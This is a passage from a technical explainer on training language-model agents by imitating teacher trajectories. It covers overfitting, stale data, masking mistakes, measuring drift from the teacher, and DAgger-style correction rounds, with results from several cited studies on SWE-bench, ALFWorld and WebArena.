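Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make a similar observation about epochs in *T2PO*. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the models' own high-scoring attempts. The training loss kept falling as they added epochs, but past some point the models reasoned worse and the later reinforcement learning suffered, so they stopped at five epochs or fewer. They don't quantify the damage either. The fine-tuning stage still helped, raising their method's final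 success rate on WebShop from 61.3% to 81.6%. They attribute this to fewer malformed actions and a narrower range of actions to explore. Some narrowing is therefore useful, but it is hard to know when to stop.

Fu and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by rewording the list of permitted commands that ALFWorld gives the agent. They reworded the commands in five ways that kept the meaning, for example changing "take {object} from {place}" to "from {place} take {object}", and ran the fine-tuned agents again.

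| Model (8 billion parameters) | Success, original wording | Average over five rewordings | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, no trajectory fine-tuning | 22.4% | 21.2% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned on AgentGym | 61.9% | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuned on Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 30.9% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuned on AgentRefine | 44.8% | 49.3% | 44.8% |

AgentGym and Agent-FLAN both contain ALFWorld trajectories, and the success rates of models trained on them fell by about half when the wording changed. Much of what these models had learned was evidently the exact commands. On average they still outperformed the model with no trajectory fine-tuning, so some of the skill carried over. AgentRefine's stability is less impressive than it looks because its training data contain no ALFWorld trajectories, so its model had no commands to memorise.

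The Agent-FLAN student also did badly in other environments. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it solved 1.1% of the tasks, compared with 7.8% for Llama 3 Instruct. In one attempt, it looked for a fork in a drawer and on a countertop, which exist in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld, and then issued the restart command repeatedly.

Training on trajectories can also damage abilities unrelated to acting as an agent. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on trajectories and code without chat data, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, fell from 48.3% to 23.1%. That is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected format as well as lost some knowledge. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the reason-then-act format of the trajectories. Replacing a tenth of the training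 mix with chat data brought the score back to 47.7%.

### Old data describe old states

The fourth mechanism would operate even with a large, balanced dataset. In the first section's example, training a base policy on its own successes raised its share of good edits from 20% to 60%. Suppose a good edit still leads to success 60% of the time and a poor one 10%.

| Kind of attempt | Base policy | Retrained policy |
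|---|---|---|
| Good edit, success | 12% | 36% |
| Good edit, failure | 8% | 24% |
| Poor edit, success | 8% | 4% |
| Poor edit, failure | 72% | 36% |

Failures that follow a good edit make up 40% of the retrained policy's failures, up from 10% of the base policy's. To improve further, the agent needs to learn what to do when a good edit isn't enough. The old data contain few attempts where this happened, and the filter discarded them all.

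The kept successes are also out of date. Poor edits that happened to work make up 8 of every 20 successes in the old data, but only 4 of every 40 from the retrained policy. Further training on the old set would therefore keep the agent at 60% good edits, while training on new successes from the retrained policy would raise it to 90%.

How much this matters depends on how far the policy has moved. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the attempts often came from a model a few updates behind the one being trained. Doubling the estimated lag left the success rate on WebShop about the same (81.0% at the shorter lag, 81.4% and 81.6% at the longer one). But their updates were small, and a complete fine-tuning run changes a model far more than a few such updates.

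Data can go out of date in other ways too. In safety training, developers often reuse fixed sets of model answers to teach a new model not to flatter users or comply with disguised harmful requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) identify two problems with this. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes its guidelines but the old answers keep teaching the previous ones. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, and training on them can make the new model less capable.

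Their alternative is to generate the answers with the model being trained. They ask it a question without the misleading cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, then train it to give the same response when the cue is present. They tested this method against sycophancy on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models, comparing it with training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fresh answers led to greater resistance to the cue and higher MMLU accuracy for every model, except for a tie on resistance for the smallest. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker than most of these models and comes from a different developer, so the test doesn't show whether the age or the quality of the answers caused the difference.

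Their method also collects data only once, just before a single epoch of training. Each new model gets fresh data, but the data are not updated as the model changes, and the method can only reinforce good behaviour the model already shows. For an agent, the counterpart of specification staleness is a change in its tools or command format. The rewording test suggests that even a small change like this can undo much of what a student learned from old trajectories.

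### Choosing better trajectories from one pass

The simplest correction is to limit the number of successes kept from each task. Suppose the developer makes ten attempts at each of the three tasks in the first example and keeps at most three successes from each. The hardest task's expected share of the data rises from 3% to about 8%, and the easiest task's falls from 62% to 47%. The limit reduces repetition and some of the bias towards easy tasks, but it doesn't add data, so ten attempts at the hardest task still produce no successes 60% of the time.

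Developers can also choose which parts of the data to train on. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, select steps within each web-browsing trajectory. They give each step $j$ a score $\Phi(j)$ for how closely the page matches the user's goal, and each pair of steps a score $D(i,j)$ for how much their pages or responses differ. The selected set $J$ should maximise

$$\sum_{j \in J} \Phi(j) + \lambda \sum_{\substack{i,j \in J \\ i<j}} D(i,j)$$

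where $\lambda$ sets the weight on diversity. Finding the best set exactly is slow, so the method starts with the best pair and adds one step at a time.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on steps from AgentTrek, a collection of synthetic web trajectories, and tested it on WebArena-Lite, whose tasks and sites do not come from AgentTrek. The success rate was 5.5% before training, 10.9% after training on all 52,000 steps, 9.1% with 10,000 random steps and 14.5% with 10,000 steps selected for both relevance and diversity. Selecting for relevance alone gave 10.9%. Selecting for diversity alone gave 7.9%, lower than random selection, seemingly because it brought in irrelevant steps. The lead over the full dataset amounts to only six of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, and on the complete WebArena benchmark it was 0.8 points.

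Selecting trajectories can also narrow a student's behaviour. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on sets of 500 to 2,000 trajectories chosen in different ways. Han scored each student on how well it predicted held-out trajectories, because models of this size solve almost no SWE-bench tasks. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories, keeping only successful ones was no better than choosing at random. Going from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss by almost 13%, far more than any selection rule did at those sizes.

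With 2,000 training trajectories, selecting those with few repeated errors and other signs of efficiency gave a lower loss on high-scoring test trajectories than random selection (0.373 against 0.387), but a slightly higher loss on low-scoring ones (0.427 against 0.419). The selection made the student better at predicting trajectories like those in its training set and worse at predicting the rest.

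### Steering the collection

Li, Yu and colleagues change how they collect trajectories. Their collector analyses earlier attempts at an issue and writes rules to recognise points where those attempts diverged or went wrong, such as an edit followed by more reading and no test run. When a new attempt reaches such a point, the agent proposes several next actions without access to the earlier attempts. The collector briefly runs two of these actions from the same saved state and continues with the one that makes clearer progress. The finished trajectory contains only what the agent itself wrote, so the student doesn't learn to depend on advice it won't have later.

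They then trained a 124-billion-parameter student on five trajectories per issue, successful or not. The student scored 65.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 42.8% on SWE-bench Pro when trained on guided trajectories, compared with 63.3% and 41.2% when trained on independent attempts. Guidance requires five earlier attempts, so a fairer comparison is training on the best five of ten independent attempts, which gave 64.1% and 41.9%. Each figure averages three training runs, and every run on guided trajectories beat every run on independent attempts.

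The evidence that the history made the difference is weaker. The same collector without history scored 63.4% and 42.0%, and the confidence intervals for the gap between the two versions include zero on both benchmarks. The version without history produced 37 more successful trajectories than independent sampling, but its student gained only 0.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The number of successful trajectories therefore appears to be a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from them.

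### Using mistakes and failed attempts

Demonstrations without mistakes don't show an agent how to recover from them. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole trajectories, including the environment's responses, and required at least two mistakes and corrections in each. They masked the mistaken turns in the training loss, as developers usually do with observations.

With 8,000 trajectories, this student did better than one trained on error-free data in four of five environments. In the grid world BabyAI, it solved 37.1% of tasks, compared with 30.4% for the other student, but in ALFWorld the two were about level (48.5% and 49.3%). Without the mask, its success rate fell to 23.2% in BabyAI and 29.9% in ALFWorld. GPT-4o generated the mistakes, which may not match the student's own errors.

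Real trajectories also contain mistakes. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a filter that searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the action that caused each one, except where the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. This added more than 2 points in the paper's own evaluation. Li, Yu and colleagues applied a similar mask to their data and gained 0.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to attempts that failed altogether. A second language model reads each failed trajectory once and labels every step as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery. Training then masks the mistakes and uses the remaining steps. In its own account of the method, JetBrains Research describes checking 20 failed attempts from the SWE-smith data by hand and finding that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction.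 The rest were code exploration, harmless commands and other sound work.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different parts of the SWE-smith data and averaged seven runs for each result on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Trajectories | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Failed attempts | 5,000 | 27.7% |
| Failed and successful attempts | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| Failed attempts, mistakes masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
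| Successful attempts | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Failed attempts with mistakes masked, and successful attempts | 10,000 | 32.2% |

Failed attempts alone produced most of the improvement, so the student gets much of its benefit from the teacher's general way of working. Filtering for success added about 3 points at equal dataset size. Masking the mistakes raised the result from 28.5% to 32.2%, with 10,000 trajectories in both cases. Masking had a smaller advantage over training on successful attempts alone, 1.3 points, and used twice as many trajectories.

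Step-level masking also keeps tasks that a success filter would remove entirely. But on a task the teacher never solved, the student learns how to explore the code without seeing an example of the fix. The recoveries in this data start from the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make different ones.

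## How to tell whether the data no longer match the agent

Training loss can fall smoothly even when the student has any of the problems described so far, so a developer has to run the student on whole tasks to detect them. It makes sense to check first whether there is a problem, then at which turn it begins, and finally what kind it is.

### Held-out loss against finished tasks

Developers usually choose between saved versions of a model (checkpoints) by computing the loss on data they kept out of training. For an agent, that data is normally more teacher trajectories, so the loss measures how well the student predicts the teacher's actions in states the teacher reached. Developers can check for a mismatch by also running each checkpoint on full tasks and plotting its success rate next to its held-out loss.

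In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues found that a student's accuracy in predicting its teacher can be a poor guide to its success on tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on successful trajectories from two larger open models and tested it on WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as filling in forms in ServiceNow's business software. On new versions of the training tasks, the learning rate that gave the lowest predictive accuracy produced the best agent. On tasks of a new kind, all the learning rates ended with similar predictive accuracy, but one of the students lost the ability to do the tasks.

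Reading the attempts of a student that got worse with training showed that, after 10,240 training samples, it had almost stopped reasoning before it acted. Whenever the task was to change the current user, it first clicked element "a324", which appears in the prompt only as an example of how to format an answer.

Newer work also found that stopping at the lowest held-out loss can miss the best agents. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned the same model on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld for up to 50 epochs and tested it on full tasks throughout. Held-out loss reached its minimum early and then rose, while success often kept improving until much later, even on types of task that were not in the training data. But some late checkpoints collapsed, and Wang and colleagues found that too many epochs did harm in their own set-up, so training for longer isn't a safe rule either.

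*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), the most careful test, compared held-out error with success in 930 rollouts of a robot arm that had to drop a ball in a basket. It covered 82 checkpoints from four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each kind, lower error went with higher success, but mainly because more demonstrations improved both. For the ACT policy, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced about −0.89. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, error and success were not reliably correlated.

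The most common failure was an arm that never left its resting position. This ended 47% of rollouts for the policy SmolVLA and 96% for one version of another policy. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the human demonstrator always moved. When SmolVLA's arm did start moving, held-out error predicted success well (a correlation of −0.81). Held-out error seems to be a decent measure in the states it covers, but it gives no information about other states.

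Held-out scores can mislead even in familiar states:

- The loss averages over tokens, and most tokens are reasoning. In the training set that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, built for web and phone agents, each step has 210 reasoning tokens on average, while a click takes only a few. Computing the loss on the action tokens separately is a cheap improvement.
- Several actions may be correct, but the recording contains only one. Yang and colleagues blame this for the weak link between step-by-step accuracy and finished tasks.
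- Similar step accuracy can hide different abilities. *DigiData* (2025) describes phone agents with 3 and 8 billion parameters whose step accuracy was nearly identical on two benchmarks but whose task success differed clearly.
- The score can also be too pessimistic. In *UItron* (2025), the same models did better on live phone apps than on recorded steps, which the paper attributes to the chance to explore and recover from errors.

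Han defends held-out loss as a stand-in for performance because it ranked four checkpoints in the same order as the similarity between their first actions and the teacher's. Four checkpoints are too few for even a perfect match to be statistically significant. The bigger problem is that this comparison can't detect drift, because the agent's own actions haven't yet changed the state when it takes its first action.

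If loss and success don't track each other, the developer can tell that the loss is unreliable, but not why. Covariate shift could be the cause, but the plot would look the same if the agent had lost reasoning ability, as Caccia and colleagues' student did.

### Distance between histories, turn by turn

The next step is to check whether the student's states differ from the teacher's, and from which turn. When states are short, it is enough to count how many do not occur in the training data. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) trained a model to imitate a teacher in a game, with each state written as a sentence. Among situations with an enemy in view and ammunition left, 8.0% of the sentences in the teacher's held-out data did not occur in the training data. When the student played, 49.2% did not occur there in one round of collection and 47.8% in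 another.

Counting fails when the state is the whole history, because almost every history is new word for word, including those from the teacher's own second attempt at a task. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured a distance instead:

1. They took two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned by behaviour cloning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 SWE-smith tasks at random and generated 50 rollouts from each model, including the teacher.
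2. At every turn, they passed the history so far through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. For each turn, they formed groups of ten embedded histories from one model and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
4. They computed the Fréchet distance between every student group and every teacher group and averaged the results.

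The Fréchet distance between two Gaussians, which people usually report in squared form, is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_e \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_e - 2(\Sigma_s \Sigma_e)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $s$ stands for the student and $e$ for the teacher. With a single number per history, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the teacher's histories have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the student's have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, then $d^2 = 9 + 1 = 10$. The distance therefore grows if the student goes somewhere else on average, and also if its attempts vary more or less than the teacher's.

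For both students, the distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Behaviour cloning had not kept them near the teacher, even though both had trained on its trajectories. The distance between two groups of the teacher's own rollouts stayed very low, so the rise is unlikely to be just noise from small groups.

The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than its height. The sample is only ten tasks, and ten histories can vary in at most nine independent directions out of 4,096, so each Gaussian describes the spread very roughly. Late turns include only the attempts that are still running, which may be the ones in trouble, so some of the rise after turn 30 could come from which attempts last that long. The embedding model also responds to wording, so a student that takes the same steps as the teacher but describes them differently will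 appear to have drifted. Lauffer and colleagues got a similar curve with another distance measure (KL divergence), but that doesn't test whether another embedding model would also give one.

Some evidence links position in an embedding space to success. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) embedded the actions and observations of agents on three benchmarks and trained a simple classifier for each task to separate successes from failures. On new rollouts of the same task, the best classifiers ranked a random success above a random failure up to 95% of the time. But these classifiers learned from labelled outcomes, whereas distance from a teacher is measured without them. A student can end up far from the teacher by finding its own good route, so it makes sense to plot the distance separately for the student's successful and failed attempts. If the two curves look the same, the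 drift is probably harmless.

### Disagreement with the teacher in the student's own states

An unfamiliar state matters only if the student acts badly in it. To test this directly, the developer can let the student run and compare its choice at each step with what the teacher would do there. If the actions are discrete, the fraction of steps on which they disagree estimates $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ in Ross and colleagues' linear bound.

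Language models produce free text, so Li and colleagues compared token probabilities. For a context $c$, meaning everything the student has read and written up to the next token, the reverse KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_e(y \mid c)}$$

Reverse KL measures how much more probable each token is under the student than under the teacher, on a log scale, averaged over the tokens the student would write. It is zero if the two agree exactly. "Reverse" means that the average is weighted by the student's probabilities, whereas forward KL uses the teacher's.

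If the teacher gives command A a probability of 99% and command B 1%, a student that picks each half the time has a reverse KL of 1.61. If the teacher instead gives each command 50% and the student always picks A, reverse KL is only 0.69, while forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL is therefore good at detecting actions the teacher would avoid, but it penalizes a student only mildly for narrowing to one of the teacher's several approaches.

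Li and colleagues ran their 4-billion-parameter student once on each of 100 SWE-Gym tasks and averaged the reverse KL over the contexts it reached. Under supervised fine-tuning on teacher trajectories, this average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose again to about 0.126 as training continued. Under their version of DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

They attribute the rebound to covariate shift, which is plausible, but a student that had overfitted its training trajectories could produce the same curve. Measuring reverse KL on held-out teacher trajectories as well would help separate the two, because covariate shift should raise the divergence mainly in the student's own states, while overfitting should also raise it on the held-out trajectories.

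The rebound is also small. A value of 0.10 means the student's tokens are typically about 11% more probable under the student than under the teacher, and 0.126 means about 13%. Over the later part of training, the supervised student's score on a fixed set of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks fell from a peak of 20% to 19%, or one task.

This test needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models generally don't provide. It also assumes that the teacher is a good judge of states it would never have reached, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

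- *ADWIN* (2026) found that the teacher's predictions spread over more and more possible tokens as it read further into text that a student had written.
- *SOD* (2026) argues that a series of failed tool calls in the history makes the teacher's probabilities unreliable.
- In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a teacher's accuracy over eight benchmarks was 4.1 points lower when it continued a student's partial answer than when it started afresh. Reinforcement learning on complete problems made the teacher better at starting afresh but widened the gap to 7.5 points.

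A teacher's actions can also match those of a student that is stuck. Lauffer and colleagues show one trajectory in which a 32-billion-parameter student spends 29 turns reading the same few files without finding the bug, and Claude then takes over. Claude first views the next two sections of the file the student had open, much as the student had been doing, and only then identifies the bug. Comparing the two models' actions at those two turns would have shown almost no disagreement, although Claude was about to solve the task and the student was making no progress.

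### New tasks, repeated attempts and kinds of failure

The remaining checks use only outcomes, so they work without access to a teacher. Each is much more informative if the developer also runs the base policy.

To test for overfitting to the training tasks, compare success on familiar and unfamiliar types. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* trained Ministral 3-8B on the easier types of ALFWorld task only:

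| Ministral 3-8B | New tasks of the easier types | Harder types, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 98.6% | 34.4% |

The first row shows that training helped on both kinds of task, although a gap of 64 points separated them after fine-tuning. The gap exists partly because the unfamiliar tasks are harder. Adding two relevant example trajectories to the fine-tuned model's prompt raised its score on the harder types to 67.2%, so missing information about those tasks explained part of the shortfall. To separate novelty from difficulty, a developer can hold out task types on which the base policy scores about as well as it does on the training types.

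Comparing success on one attempt per task with success over many attempts helps to detect narrowing. For example, a base policy might solve 10% of tasks on a single attempt and 40% at least once in ten attempts, while the student scores 30% and 35%. The student is far more reliable, but it fails all ten attempts on some tasks that the base policy solved at least once. That is a good trade for a product that gets one attempt, but a bad one if the developer plans to collect the next training set from this student, because those tasks will probably yield no successes.

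The mix of failure types shows what the student now does wrong. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a main cause to each unresolved SWE-bench Verified task, and they note that 44.3% of the on-policy distillation student's failures without a submitted patch were repetitive loops. That is a share of a very small group. Multiplying their percentages by the 466 tasks they ran gives approximate counts:

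| 4-billion-parameter student | Attempts with no patch | Share of these stuck in a loop | Tasks stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 223 | 16.0% | 36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11 | 30.5% | 3 |
| On-policy distillation | 7 | 44.3% | 3 |
| DAgger-style training | 10 | 22.7% | 2 |

Every kind of imitation here nearly eliminated these loops, and the last three rows differ by a single task. The counts for submitted patches are large enough to be useful. About 13 patches failed with syntax or runtime errors before fine-tuning and about 71 after supervised fine-tuning, probably because many attempts that used to end without a patch now end with a broken one.

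A language model's diagnosis of a failure is also limited by how much of the attempt it sees. Lauffer and colleagues gave their model the last 20 turns of each failed attempt. That is enough to recognise a loop or a wrong patch, but in a long attempt the mistake that caused it may have come much earlier. To find that mistake, a developer still has to read some trajectories from the beginning, and the turn where the distance curve starts to rise is a reasonable place to look first.

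## Collecting further rounds with a teacher's corrections

When a student acts badly in states its training data never covered, the most direct remedy is to collect those states and get the right action for each from the teacher. A developer can do this once or repeat it as the student changes. DAgger repeats it, and most correction methods for language-model agents simplify DAgger in some way.

### The procedure

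DAgger usually starts from a student trained by behaviour cloning and from the teacher trajectories it trained on. In Li and colleagues' notation, round $i$ goes as follows:

1. Mix the two policies. On every turn the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$, and the student acts otherwise. This gives the mixture $\mu_i = \beta_i \pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\theta_i}$.
2. Run the mixture on a batch of tasks.
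3. Ask the teacher for its action $a_e$ in every state $s$ that the mixture reached, including the states where the student acted.
4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds, $\mathcal{D}_i$, to form a larger dataset, $\mathcal{D}_{i+1}$.
5. Train the next student on all of $\mathcal{D}_{i+1}$ with the ordinary supervised loss.
6. Lower $\beta$ towards zero and start the next round.

The teacher's share of the actions, $\beta$, ranges from 1, where a round is just another teacher pass, to 0, where every state comes from the student. It starts high because a weak student reaches states that a better one never would, and labels for those states are mostly wasted. The student's actions determine which states come up and remain in the model's input, but the loss excludes them.

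AggreVaTe, a later method by Ross and Bagnell, replaces the coin flip on every turn with a single handover. The student acts for the first $\kappa$ turns, where $\kappa$ is random, and the teacher finishes the task. The original 2014 version used the teacher's completion to evaluate the action at the handover. Work on language-model agents has mostly kept the handover but not the evaluation.

### One repair task over two rounds

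In the invented date-parsing example from the first section, the search for `parse_date` returns two files: `dates.py`, which contains the bug, and `forms.py`, which only calls the function. A student trained on teacher trajectories attempts the task with a teacher's share of 50%, so a coin flip decides who acts on each turn. The teacher acts on turns 1, 4 and 5.

| Turn | Who acts | Action taken | Teacher's label |
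|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | Search for `parse_date` | Same |
| 2 | Student | Open `forms.py` | Open `dates.py` |
| 3 | Student | Edit `forms.py` to add a time zone | Open `dates.py` |
| 4 | Teacher | Undo the edit and open `dates.py` | Same |
| 5 | Teacher | Correct the parser | Same |
| 6 | Student | Run the tests | Same |
| 7 | Student | Submit | Same |

This attempt adds seven pairs to the data. From turn 3 onward the history contains the wrong file, so the last five pairs have states that no direct teacher trajectory would contain. They show the student how to recover from the mistake and that it should still test and submit normally afterward. The label at turn 3 is untested because the environment ran the student's edit instead.

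After retraining, the student opens the right file. In the second round, the teacher's share is 20%, and the teacher acts only on turn 6.

| Turn | Who acts | Action taken | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student | Search for `parse_date` | Same |
| 2 | Student | Open `dates.py` | Same |
| 3 | Student | Edit that sets every time zone to UTC | Edit that keeps the zone in the input |
| 4 | Student | Run the tests; one fails | Same |
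| 5 | Student | Run the tests again | Read the failing test |
| 6 | Teacher | Replace the UTC edit with the right one | Same |
| 7 | Student | Run the tests | Same |
| 8 | Student | Submit | Same |

The student now makes mistakes that its earlier mistake had hidden. In round 1 it never attempted the real fix on its own, so it never saw a failing test, and its habit of rerunning tests without reading them could not show up. A single round of corrections can cover only the mistakes the student makes at the time.

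### Why the data accumulate

The second round contains no example of recovering from `forms.py`, because the student no longer opens it. If the developer trained on the second round alone, the student could forget how to recover and perhaps start opening the wrong file again. Training on round 3 alone would then correct that mistake again but undo whatever round 2 had fixed. Training on the data from all rounds keeps the student from cycling between mistakes.

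The theory behind DAgger requires an update rule with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds is about as low as that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight for all the rounds. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) point out in *Better than Your Teacher* that two kinds of update have this property. One retrains on the accumulated data. The other trains only on the new round's data but penalises the student for moving far from the previous policy. This penalty also protects what the student learned in earlier rounds, by limiting changes to its weights instead of reusing the old data.

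A developer who accumulates data still has to choose which weights to start from. Suppose each of five rounds adds 500 trajectories.

- Retraining from the base model on everything so far takes 500 + 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 + 2,500 = 7,500 trajectories per epoch over the five rounds. Every trajectory in the final student's training gets the same weight.
- Continuing from the last checkpoint on everything so far costs the same if the number of epochs is the same. With three epochs per round, though, the oldest trajectories pass through training 15 times and the newest three times, which invites the overfitting to repeated tasks described earlier.
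- Continuing from the last checkpoint on new data alone takes 2,500 trajectories per epoch in total. It is the cheapest option and the most exposed to forgetting.

Language-model work often trains each round only on the newest data, which takes the least compute, even when it calls the method DAgger. Li and colleagues collect 512 attempts per round and train on them for three epochs with a small learning rate before collecting the next batch. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a new adapter (a small set of extra weights) to the previous model in each round and trains it on that round's data. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) also discards older corrections, but mixes three parts of original teacher data with one part of new data in every batch.

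Choudhury and Sodhi come closest to a direct comparison. On ALFWorld tasks of the kinds seen in training, supervised training on the accumulated corrections raised their student's success rate from 68.6% to 96.4%. Two preference-based methods that stay close to the previous policy reached 74.3% and 87.1%. These results favour accumulation, but the methods also use different losses, and the preference-based ones train on pairs of a corrected and an uncorrected action. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which weights training should start from.

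### Corrections that run to the end of the task

Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* gives two practical reasons why DAgger is awkward to use with language-model agents. The teacher supplies only single actions, so there is no complete teacher attempt for a test suite to check. And if the teacher answers at every turn of the student's attempt, its software has to reprocess the long history each time instead of reusing earlier computation.

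Lauffer and colleagues get around both with on-policy expert corrections, which use the AggreVaTe handover:

1. Draw a handover turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history into the teacher's prompt format and let the teacher finish. Nothing tells the teacher that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Discard the attempt if it fails the unit tests, or if the student submitted before the handover.
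5. Discard it also if any action occurs three times in a row, or if the agent issues 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
6. Train the student with the loss masked on its own turns, so that it learns only from the teacher's part.

The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 trajectories from the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The teacher succeeded in 62.3% of the attempts it took over from the student, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. Claude had solved all of these tasks before, so some of the failures probably reflect damage that the student did before the handover. The success filter removes the failed attempts, so the training set over-represents mistakes that the teacher could repair.

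| Further training data for the 32-billion student | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 more teacher trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 teacher trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 teacher trajectories | 40.0% |
| The same, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The most important comparison is between the two students trained on almost the same number of trajectories. The one trained with corrections in place of about a third of the teacher's full attempts solved 40.0% of the 500 tasks, and the other solved 36.0%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so the experiment supports the method but is not conclusive.

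It is less clear how the corrected student compares with other people's models. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on ordinary teacher trajectories, has a published score of 40.2%, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues evaluated it in their own set-up. Their result is the fairer comparison, but the 3.8-point difference between the two evaluations is about as large as the gain from the corrections.

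Masking accounts for nearly all of the gain at this size. Without it, the student also trains on its own turns from the successful attempts, and some of those are bad. In the attempt described in the previous section, for example, the student spent 29 turns reading files without progress before Claude completed the task and the tests passed, so unmasked training would have reinforced those turns. When a language model classified the submitted patches that did not solve the task, it attributed 40.8% of them to a failure to follow instructions before this training, 24.2% after training with the mask and 47.0% after training without it. At 7 billion parameters, masking made no difference.

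The repetition filter removed only 3.6% of the larger student's trajectories, but leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 points. For the 7-billion-parameter student, whose teacher was a 32-billion-parameter open model, the filter removed 8.5%. Training with the filter raised that student's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, from 13.3% to 17%, while training without it lowered the score to 11%. Lauffer and colleagues explain that long runs of nearly identical actions have an outsized effect on training. Since the mask already hides the student's loops, the harm presumably comes from the teacher reading a repetitive history after the handover and continuing the loops.

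They also tested whether the timing of the handover matters by training three students, each on 372 corrections and the same 372 teacher trajectories. The students scored 31.0% with handovers at turns 0–6, 32.4% at turns 7–15 and 32.6% at turns 16–30. Later handovers put the teacher in states further from those it reaches itself, so this trend is plausible, but the best and worst students differ by only eight tasks. The student trained on the earliest handovers did no better than the student before further training, which scored 31.2%.

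Lauffer and colleagues collected corrections only once. They note that the student's part of each attempt becomes out of date as training changes the student, and they suggest collecting corrections in several rounds to fix this, but they did not try it.

### Mixing turn by turn

Li and colleagues did run several rounds, with two ways of sharing the work. Their turn-level version is DAgger's mixture. The teacher's share follows

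$$\beta_i = \max\big(0.6,\; 1.0 - 0.2\,(i-1)\big)$$

which gives 100%, 80%, 60%, 60% and 60% over five rounds. Their takeover version lets the student act for up to 40 turns and then hands over to the teacher, with longer student stretches as training goes on. In both versions the teacher labels every state, including those in the student's stretch. Lauffer and colleagues instead leave the student's stretch out of training.

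The filter is also looser, since it removes only attempts that end without a valid patch and keeps those that fail the tests. This makes sense for turn-level mixing, because the outcome of a mixed attempt is weak evidence of whether each of the teacher's labels was right.

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
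| Takeover version | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level version | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks tested, the turn-level version solved about 20 more tasks than supervised fine-tuning with the 4-billion-parameter student and about 30 more with the 8-billion-parameter student. On 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, it solved 2 more and 7 more, respectively. The turn-level version did better with both students, which is more convincing than either gap alone.

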